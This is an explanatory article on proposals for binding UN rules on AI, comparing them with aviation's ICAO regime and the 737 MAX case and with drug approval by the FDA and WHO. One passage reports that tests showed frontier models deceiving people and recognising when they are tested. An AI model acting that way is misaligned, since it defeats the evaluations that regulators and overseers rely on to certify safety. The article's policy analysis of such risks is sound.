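# Binding UN rules on AI, and the comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy

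## The claim about trusted technologies, and what makes a rule binding

On 24 November 2026, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), told the Security Council that the companies building artificial intelligence (AI) must answer for what they build. He argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are among the technologies people trust most, and that they "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account". He wanted the same standard for AI. The quotation is from *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

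The Security Council is the UN's fifteen-member body for international peace and security. No UN body today licenses AI models or inspects the companies that train them. The existing rules are national and European laws, one treaty, and many declarations and pledges. Guterres urged governments the day before his speech, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the request. It remains unclear whether the history of the three older technologies supports him and whether any UN body has the legal power to impose comparable rules on AI.

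### Four premises in one sentence

Guterres's argument needs four things to be true.

1. People do trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.
2. They trust them because somebody held the makers to account, and not mainly for another reason, such as familiarity or better engineering.
3. International bodies supplied a part of that accountability which national governments could not have supplied alone.
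4. AI resembles these technologies closely enough for the same method to work again.

The premise that people trust these technologies looks easiest to test, though it fits nuclear energy less well than aviation or medicine. The premise that accountability produced that trust is harder to test. Accountability may have made aircraft safer, and safety may then have led passengers to trust them, in which case Guterres is right, but indirectly. But airlines also had commercial reasons to prevent crashes, and regulators deserve less of the credit to the extent that those reasons made flying safer.

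The premise about international bodies is implicit in the word "we". Guterres has made the comparison at least three times, each time referring to a different kind of safeguard. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, he gave examples "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" and credited the international community with agreeing on rules and building institutions. Those are agreements between states. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that in Geneva in July 2026 he said, "We do not let medicine reach a child until it is proven safe," and added that every toy is tested. Testing of that kind, before a product goes on sale, is largely the work of national regulators. Only the November version is about holding manufacturers responsible for harm. Evidence for one version does little to support the others. For instance, the fact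 that two governments kept an arms-control treaty is no reason to expect a company to compensate the people its product injures.

Whether AI is similar enough to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy depends largely on exactly what regulators did in those fields, and therefore on what an accountability regime is.

### The parts of an accountability regime

An accountability regime is the licensing, inspection, investigation, liability and penalties that make those who build or run a technology answer for harm. Restaurants, for example, are subject to all five. The owner needs a licence before opening, and a health inspector visits the kitchen. If guests fall ill, officials investigate which dish, and perhaps which supplier, caused the outbreak. Liability lets the guests sue for their losses, and the city can penalise the owner by imposing a fine or closing the restaurant.

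These parts depend on one another. Owners take inspectors seriously largely because the authority can withdraw their licence. Without an investigation, a sick guest may be unable to prove what caused the illness, and so unable to hold the owner liable. The findings of an investigation can also change the conditions for the next licence. Liability and penalties both cost the owner money, but damages compensate the people who were ill, while an owner can be fined for a filthy kitchen that has not yet made anyone ill.

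By this measure, the framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown goes about halfway. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reproduces the UN's own news report, lists common safety measures and testing methods, standards, some transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply these measures. Independent evaluation is close to inspection. Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which investigators would need to know about. But the list doesn't include a licence, a duty to compensate or a penalty, which are surely what most people would first expect from a promise to "hold their makers to account". The framework is a starting point for negotiation, so governments may yet add them, though they would then need a way to make the result law.

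### Four routes, three of which can bind

A binding rule is one that a state is legally obliged to follow. Recommendations and pledges, which lawyers call soft law, can change what governments do, but a government that ignores one breaks no legal obligation. The Secretary-General cannot issue binding rules. The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, makes him its chief administrative officer. He may bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention, but the Council decides how to respond.

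**General Assembly resolutions.** All 193 member states sit in the Assembly with one vote each. Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the Charter allow it to discuss almost anything, but mostly it can only recommend. The main exception is the UN budget, because members must pay the share that the Assembly assigns to them. The Assembly can also create bodies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that a resolution of 26 August 2025 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts who assess evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never before joined any discussion on AI. The strength of this route is its broad participation. Its weakness is that a state can vote for a resolution and then disregard it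 without breaking the law.

**Treaties.** A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which means formally consenting to its obligations after signing. It usually enters into force, or starts to bind those states, only after a set number have ratified it. Even modest changes can be slow. The General Assembly adopted the Charter amendment enlarging the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen on 17 December 1963, and it came into force more than twenty months later, on 31 August 1965. The main weakness of treaties is that they depend on consent. A state that is home to the leading AI developers has no obligations under a treaty it declines to ratify, however many others join.

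States can also ratify a treaty that demands little of them. The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from both the UN and the European Union (EU). The Council opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members. Its duties are principles that each party carries out through domestic law, and parties can choose how to treat the private sector. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, eight of which had negotiated or signed the convention. None of the eight took on a duty specific to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, by doing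 so, because the convention covers AI systems in general.

**Security Council decisions.** In Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind all of them without ratification. Article 103 puts that duty above any conflicting treaty. To order enforcement measures, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then require steps short of force, up to cutting off economic relations, and the Charter's general bar on UN intervention in domestic affairs does not prevent this. On paper, this is the fastest and widest route. Its weakness is the veto. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can block it by voting against it. The strongest AI developers are American and Chinese, so both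 of their governments hold a veto.

Guterres reminded the Council on 24 November that it has "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). But for common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, he referred governments to the Dialogue and the Panel. Neither can bind UN members, although he was addressing the only UN body that could bind them all.

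**Opt-out procedures.** Under an opt-out procedure, a rule that an international body adopts binds every member that does not object or declare a difference in time. Some of the UN's specialised agencies, which states created by separate treaties and then linked to the UN, make rules this way, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. This lets an agency revise technical rules without a new round of ratifications, but a state that dislikes a rule can decline it. The procedure also exists only where states have ratified a founding treaty that provides for it, and there is no such treaty for AI. Article 59 of the Charter allows the UN to initiate negotiations for new specialised agencies, but the states concerned would first have to ratify a founding treaty.

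### From the state to the company

All four routes depend on a government to take the final steps. Guterres said in his speech that accountability "must also reach the companies". For that, a government has to pass a law and give a regulator powers and staff, and the regulator has to act against a firm. Any of these steps can fail. A parliament may delay the bill, copy the treaty's vaguest phrases into it, or pass a good law without funding its enforcement.

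Diplomats know the difficulty and often choose wording that avoids it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points to a document that refers to states' obligations under international law. In it, the same states only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights, a request that a company can decline without breaking any rule.

EU regulations are the exception, because they bind private companies on the EU market directly, as well as governments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes this as unlike any other instrument of international law. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a regulation. This form of law would be hard to copy at the UN. EU members gave the EU its law-making power by treaty, and individuals can rely on EU regulations in the members' ordinary courts. UN members have given the Assembly no similar power, and Article 48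 of the Charter leaves it to members to carry out even Security Council decisions.

A hypothetical case from the Bridgetown summit shows a limit of a purely national approach. An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, whether the lab that built an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) should pay if the agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said it should. But if a court in Barbados awarded damages and the company kept its offices and money in California, the bank would probably need an American court to help it collect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the general point that a national regulator has authority over domestic firms but limited reach abroad, whereas a treaty could create a verification body able to inspect in every state that signed. (Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.) A treaty could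 also oblige each party to make its own AI companies pay for harm abroad, but the bank would benefit only if the United States ratified the treaty and gave it effect in American law.

Mottley's second idea, which needs no treaty, was to make a "kill switch" a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France made a related proposal in a video message. He argued that market access should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Individual governments can use market access to put pressure on companies, but this works best for governments whose markets companies most need to keep. That is a reason for small states to want a common rule more than large ones do.

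Companies can also make their own promises. In September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together a number of AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres said the same month that voluntary pauses in development will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify. A company that joins an unverifiable pause loses ground to rivals without knowing whether they have stopped too.

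### What it means for capabilities to outpace oversight

In Bridgetown, Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He meant this as a demand. Models can go faster, and many of the people closest to them think they already do. Capabilities outpace oversight when developers release systems with new abilities before anyone outside the company has identified them, decided which are too dangerous, and enforced a limit.

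The delay begins before diplomats start drafting, at the stage of gathering evidence. According to Le Poidevin of Reuters, the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 described a dilemma in which policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but it is hard to gather that evidence as fast as the technology changes. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said in a statement published by the United Nations that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt." A regulator might, for example, spend a year designing a test of whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network. By the time the test becomes compulsory, the developer may have replaced the model twice, and the newest version may help with the break-in in a way the test does not cover.

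Bengio told the Dialogue that tests had shown frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, Johnson reported. An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not it is being inspected. If a model behaves well because it has detected the inspection, even a prompt and well-funded regulator can certify an unsafe model. This difference counts against the premise that AI is similar enough to the older technologies for the comparison to hold, and quicker lawmaking would not remove it.

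Not everyone who sees the gap wants to close it by slowing AI down. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

Still, oversight does not require new treaty rules for every new model. A treaty could set a few lasting duties, such as testing before release and reporting serious incidents, and leave the technical detail to a body that revises it as models change. States would then go through slow ratification only once, at the start, and later updates could take only as long as a technical committee needs to agree on them. Aviation is the first case to examine because its regulators have worked in roughly this way since the 1940s.

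## Aviation standards, which bind states unless they opt out

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, still underlies flights between countries. Governments signed it in Chicago that December, and it entered into force in April 1947, after twenty-six states had ratified it. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN specialised agency with 193 member states. Most of the detailed rules came later and did not go through ratification. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, across nineteen annexes to the Convention and six sets of procedures. The recommended practices are advisory, so only the standards can bind states.

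Article 1 of the Convention recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and under Article 6 no scheduled international service may fly over or into a country without that country's permission. An airline that wants to fly from Nairobi to Paris therefore needs permission from France and every state along the route. Article 33 obliges states to accept one another's certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences, as long as the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Much of the standards' force comes from that condition, because a country that drops below the minimum can no longer insist that others accept its aircraft.

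These rules apply only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", those used in military, customs and police service. When governments write their own rules for state aircraft, they need only have due regard for the safety of civil traffic. The exclusion depends on how an aircraft is used, which is usually easy to establish. The use of an AI model would be much harder to establish, since a hospital and an army can use the same model at the same time. An AI treaty with a similar exclusion would leave out many of the uses that most concern the Security Council.

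### How one standard became binding

Under Articles 54 and 90, the ICAO Council, a body of 36 states elected by the full membership, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, currently 24 states. The Council then sends the text to all members. The standard takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of members, now 97 states, register their disapproval. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no majority has done so in more than seventy years.

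A state can opt out of a standard even if it cannot block its adoption. Article 38 requires any state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, to notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council must then tell every other member. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I* (2022), a letter to governments, describes the result as "conditional binding force". Disapproving of a standard does not count as notifying a difference, so a government whose objection fails must still send a separate notification to opt out.

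The letter concerned a standard prompted by the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in March 2014, with 239 people on board. It requires new aeroplanes above 27 tonnes that are in distress to transmit automatically, at least once a minute, information that reveals their position. Marin (2016), an ICAO official, set out the timetable in *Aircraft Tracking GADSS Update*. ICAO's technical commission began its review in January 2015, governments received the proposal for comment that May, and the Council adopted the standard in the first half of 2016 (ICAO's own documents give both 2 March and 10 May). That was rather faster than the roughly two years ICAO normally takes from proposal to adoption. The standard took effect in July 2016 and was to apply to aircraft built from January 2021.

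Aviation Today (2020) reported in May that very few national authorities had put the requirement into their regulations. By then ICAO had surveyed the industry and moved the date to January 2023, partly because states had not published certification requirements in enough detail for manufacturers to work from. The pandemic then disrupted deliveries and certification work. Manufacturers said that up to 1,050 aircraft built without the system would reach customers late, and in July 2022 the Council allowed until January 2025 to comply. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024), a bulletin from the last week of December, recorded that certain manufacturers would miss that deadline and that some states were granting exemptions. ICAO reminded those states to notify it of the difference.

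Almost eleven years passed between the loss of the aircraft and the date the duty applied, and the vote took up little of that time. A companion standard, under which airlines track aircraft every fifteen minutes over oceans in normal flight, went from first review to application in less than four years, and Aviation Today found airlines around the world complying with it. The distress standard was slower because it required equipment that manufacturers had to develop and regulators had to certify, type by type. An opt-out procedure removes the wait for ratification, but somebody still has to work out how to meet the rule and how to check that a product meets it, and for AI, working out how to check may well take longer.

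The procedure also depends on states reporting their exceptions honestly. ICAO acknowledged in the 2022 letter that the timeliness of these notifications was "not entirely satisfactory". A state that neither complies nor gives notice breaks its obligation, and other governments may not know.

### Who enforces the standards

National authorities license airlines, ground aircraft and fine manufacturers; ICAO has no power to do so. The authority in the manufacturer's home country reviews the engineering and the tests before certifying a design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does it for Airbus. Under Article 31, the country that registers each aircraft must then issue it with a certificate of airworthiness or validate one from another country. Article 12 requires governments to ensure that people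 who break the rules of the air are prosecuted.

As a second check, other countries may inspect a foreign aircraft's certificates when it lands. If an aircraft or part failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, Article 39 of the Convention requires its certificate to list the failures, and Article 40 lets it fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. If an airline does not comply with a final ruling in a dispute between states, Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to that airline. Under Article 88, a government in default loses its vote in ICAO. Most of the pressure on weak regulators, however, comes from audits.

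ICAO's auditors examine whether a country has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to supervise its own aviation industry. The rest of the system depends on this national supervision. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average score reached 69 per cent in 2025, and that the main weaknesses were in fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) lists fifteen safety audits and six smaller validation missions for the year. At that rate, a full audit of every member would take about thirteen years, though ICAO monitors countries between visits.

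A bad ICAO audit can still hurt a country's airlines, as Thailand's experience shows. In June 2015 ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly vetted airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea restricted new services by Thai carriers. That December the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped its airlines from opening routes to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. ICAO only published the finding, and governments that controlled access to valuable destinations imposed the commercial penalties. Some proposals for an AI agency would have it certify countries in much the same way.

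### Investigation without blame

When a foreign aircraft crashes and someone is killed or seriously injured, Article 26 of the Convention requires the state where it happened to hold an inquiry, and Annex 13 sets out how. The inquiry's sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have less reason to hide a mistake if they expect their answers to be used for prevention and not in a prosecution. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may send representatives, so the investigators can draw on the manufacturer's engineers. If the investigators find a design fault, the regulator responsible for the design can order a change to every aircraft of that type.

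This complicates Guterres's account of how aviation earned trust. Accident investigation, aviation's most admired institution for learning from disasters, deliberately avoids the question of who should pay. Courts and prosecutors deal with that separately, under national law and, for airlines' liability to passengers on international flights, under another treaty. Holding makers to account and finding out what went wrong are both parts of an accountability regime, but each can interfere with the other.

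In March 2026, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents airlines, reported that states had completed only 63 per cent of investigation reports as the Convention requires for accidents between 2019 and 2023. The rate ranged from 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19 per cent in Africa. Africa also accounts for most of the accidents that IATA cannot classify precisely, often for lack of information. ICAO has since adopted standards requiring investigators to report progress to the public earlier and more often.

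### The safety record

Flying has become much safer despite these gaps. Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. By 2018–2022, according to an MIT News report on research Arnold Barnett co-wrote, the rate was one for every 13.7 million, an improvement of about 39 times. The gains have continued, with IATA reporting one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

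Figures for single years vary much more. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from ten, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. IATA, which also counts charter and cargo flights, recorded eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board.

It is harder to establish how much of the improvement is due to regulators. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 3.09 for other airlines, and members undergo a safety audit run by the industry. Better-funded airlines are probably more likely to join, so the gap does not measure the audit's effect. But it suggests that airlines with a reputation to protect do a good deal more than governments require.

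### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious recent failure of the system began in certification. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of an aircraft that first flew in the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward and changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without costly simulator training.

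The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is an old practice and partly unavoidable, because the manufacturer knows the design best and a regulator could hardly hire enough engineers to repeat all its work. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate.

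In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault. Soon afterwards, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

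Under mutual recognition, other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's mistaken finding that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe, so the mistake spread around the world. States then used control of their own airspace to help correct it. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day, but the FAA did not ground it until 13 March. Foreign regulators also reviewed the repaired design more closely than they had the original, and the EU's regulator cleared it two months after the FAA.

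Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots, who now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, banned pressuring those employees and restricted delegation for novel features. The penalties were weaker. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, but about $1.77 billion of that was compensation for its airline customers and only $244 million was a fine. Prosecutors later said Boeing had breached the settlement, but they then reached a new one, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025. The only person tried, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, was acquitted.

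The reforms also did not address every safety problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Certifying the design would not have caught that mistake, and the FAA responded with more inspections and a cap on production.

An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delegate, and probably more of it. The developers have the computing power and most of the specialists, and they often know of a new ability months before outsiders do. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator can let a company do much of the testing, but must keep enough expertise to notice when the company has changed something important.

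### Downer's argument that rules are not the main reason

People trust aviation because it has rules, according to United Nations in Ukraine's account of the July meeting in Geneva, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, gives a different explanation in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that jetliners are extraordinarily reliable but denies that tests and calculations before certification could have shown this.

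The arithmetic supports his argument. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. If the true failure rate is *r* per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours of testing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95 per cent confident after a failure-free test that the rate is no higher than *r*, engineers need that chance to be 5 per cent or less, so *rT* must be at least 3. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, *T* is three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than three centuries. Engineers therefore rely on models, component tests and assumptions about how failures combine, any of which can be wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

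Downer answers that manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from enormous experience in service. A new jetliner mostly reuses familiar materials and architecture, whose hidden faults have already come to light, sometimes in fatal accidents. Investigators find the cause, and engineers correct it and carry the correction into the next design. Manufacturers cannot make the same claim for technologies without this history. Concorde, an unusual design with a tiny fleet, had no fatal accidents for decades, but one crash in 2000 left it with a far higher fatal accident rate than ordinary jetliners. Downer extends the point to nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to provide comparable experience.

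One objection to Downer's explanation is that aircraft have changed a great deal. Airbus introduced computer-controlled flight on the A320 in the 1980s and Boeing built much of the 787 from composite materials, yet accident rates kept falling. Downer can answer that each step was cautious and drew on earlier use, often in military aircraft, but the more change he allows, the less his explanation rules out. Manufacturers may also be cautious because certification makes a new design slow and expensive. Mandatory investigation then helps competitors, as well as the company involved, learn from a crash. On this reading, the rules matter because they force the industry to learn from experience, even if they cannot prove a design safe in advance.

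The 737 MAX supports both sides. The part that failed, MCAS, was new, as Downer would predict. But Boeing played down MCAS partly because it wanted to present the aircraft as the familiar 737, so the appearance of a stable design helped to hide the danger.

### Certifying, investigating and excluding AI systems

Certification is the hardest of aviation's methods to copy for frontier AI. A new airliner typically takes five years or more to certify and then stays in production for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months and may alter a model between releases. Article 41 of the Chicago Convention also exempts designs from a new airworthiness standard if manufacturers submit them for certification within three years of its adoption. The same grace period for AI would exempt several generations of models before any had to comply.

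A regulator could instead certify the developer. Aviation already does this with airlines and repair firms, which must show that they have competent staff and a system for managing risk, but don't need a new licence for each flight. A developer might have to show that it tests for certain dangers before every release, keeps its models secure and stops a release when a test goes badly. The distress-tracking standard is also a useful precedent because it specifies a result, locating a crash site to within six nautical miles, and leaves the choice of technology open. A rule like that can still apply when the model changes, if somebody can measure the result. But nobody can yet define an acceptable rate of deception by a model in similarly measurable terms, and certifying the company would mean relying on its own claims even more than the FAA relied on Boeing's.

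The evidence from service experience is more mixed than Downer's argument might suggest. People use a popular model a huge number of times within weeks, far more quickly than an airliner accumulates flights, and this exposes common faults. It provides less reassurance about rare disasters, because the developer may replace the model before investigators understand its failures. Unlike storms and metal fatigue, people who want to misuse a model also look for its weaknesses. Aviation learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at most. If an AI accident could be far larger, waiting for one in order to learn from it is unacceptable.

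Investigation should transfer better. Governments could require developers to report serious incidents, preserve the relevant logs and the exact version of the model, and admit independent investigators who publish what they find. Investigators could run the same model again on the same inputs, whereas aviation investigators cannot fly a crashed aircraft again. They would have to allow for models that detect a test and behave differently. Near misses matter too. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies would probably disclose more under a similar promise, though they would then escape some of the punishment the public wants.

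AI has no equivalent of Article 26, however, and the article's territorial rule would not fit AI well. The state where an aircraft crashes must normally investigate, but a faulty model might cause losses in forty countries in an afternoon while a company in another country holds the logs. A treaty would have to name the lead investigator in advance and give the affected countries a right to the evidence. Some harms, such as a slow increase in fraud, may never look like incidents.

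Aviation's other rules have force because states can deny access to their markets. That power depends on geography, since an airliner has one nationality, carries its papers and has to land. An AI model reaches its users over the internet, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy it and run it on their own machines. Governments can still put pressure on companies that have local offices, rent data centres or sell to banks and hospitals, which are the customers many developers most want. Developers might also prefer a common certificate to dozens of different national tests.

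The harder problem is that AI largely lacks aviation's reciprocity. American airlines need to land abroad as much as foreign airlines need to land in the United States, so even the strongest aviation power gains when states recognise each other's certificates. Only a few countries produce frontier AI. Most of the others have no models of their own that need recognition, so they have little to bargain with except access to their customers.

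## Medicines, which national regulators approve before sale

France must normally recognise a Kenyan certificate of airworthiness, but no comparable treaty obliges it to recognise Kenya's approval of a drug. A company that wants to sell a medicine in both countries has to satisfy the authorities responsible for each. Most drug regulators require premarket approval, which means a company cannot sell a product until the regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe and works. The United States developed the most influential version, and Congress passed the two main laws behind it after disasters.

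### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none.

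Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June, five years after senators first considered a bill to reform the old law. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but did not have to show that the drug worked. The manufacturer could then sell the drug without explicit approval if the agency raised no objection within sixty days.

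Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that default. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly of the limbs, in more than 10,000 children. An American firm, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence was weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the sixty days. She worried at first about nerve damage in adults and had not predicted the birth defects, but her insistence on adequate evidence kept the drug off the American market. Richardson-Merrell had still given doctors more than two million tablets for loosely supervised trials, and the FDA identified seventeen affected births in the United States.

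In October 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, get consent from trial participants and report side effects. The FDA then asked outside scientists to review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of those for decades, which suggests that ordinary use is a poor way to tell whether a drug works.

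### From the first dose to withdrawal

The company carries the burden of proof throughout. It begins with laboratory and animal tests, and must then give the FDA thirty days to object before the first person takes the drug. Phase 1 looks for a tolerable dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 often involves up to 3,000 patients, and researchers usually assign them at random to either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The company must choose in advance the outcome that the trial will measure, such as death within five years. FDA reviewers reanalyse the data, and inspectors visit trial sites and factories. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

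After approval, the company must still report serious and unexpected side effects within fifteen days of learning of them, and the FDA can require a warning or withdraw its approval. These powers matter because trials with a few thousand patients are too small to reveal every danger.

The painkiller Vioxx is a well-documented failure. The FDA approved it in May 1999 on evidence from about 5,000 patients, which showed no clear excess of heart attacks. The next year, a larger trial by its manufacturer, Merck, found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The label carried the finding only after almost two years of negotiation. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when a trial meant to show that it prevented bowel polyps found about twice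 as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. By then some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Many of these patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so no single heart attack had looked suspicious, and only a comparison group could reveal the excess. The FDA also lacked the power to order a new safety study or a label change after approval until Congress granted it both powers in 2007. The courts did more than the regulator to make Merck pay, and in the same year the company agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement of most of the American lawsuits.

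Premarket approval also harms patients who go without a useful drug while its maker gathers evidence, and these patients are harder to count. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably improving their quality. His critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA now reviews applications much faster, largely because the fees companies have paid since 1992 fund more reviewers. The same system for AI would also delay some useful products.

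### The World Health Organization's unused power

No UN body licenses medicines. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, comes closest through its prequalification programme, which it began for vaccines in 1987 and extended to medicines in 2001. Its assessors examine a manufacturer's evidence, inspect the factory and list the products that meet WHO's standards. UNICEF and other large buyers use the list to decide what to purchase for poorer countries. A manufacturer that fails can still legally sell wherever it has a licence, but it loses access to some very large customers. National regulators with few staff can also rely on WHO's assessment, though they still issue the licence themselves.

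The UN could copy this for AI without a treaty, by listing models that its agencies and willing governments may buy. But the pressure would be much weaker, because international agencies buy a large share of the vaccines used in poor countries and only a tiny share of the world's AI services.

WHO also publishes norms, for instance on good manufacturing practice, which bind companies only where a government writes them into law. Much of the detailed harmonisation happens outside the UN, in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 so that companies would not have to repeat tests for each market. Experts from the regulators and industry draft a guideline, the regulators hold public consultations on it in their own jurisdictions, and each regulator then puts the agreed version into effect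 under its own law. A company can therefore submit largely the same file to the Japanese and US regulators, although they may still reach different decisions. An AI version might start with the few countries that have capable testing institutes. It would also let developers take part when regulators write the tests, as drug companies do in the ICH.

Article 21 of WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, in which all members sit, adopt regulations on the safety, purity and potency of medicines in international trade. Under Article 22, these bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. In more than seventy-five years, the Assembly has never used this power for medicines. Governments evidently preferred to make decisions about drugs nationally. Members of an AI agency with the same legal power might be equally reluctant to let it act.

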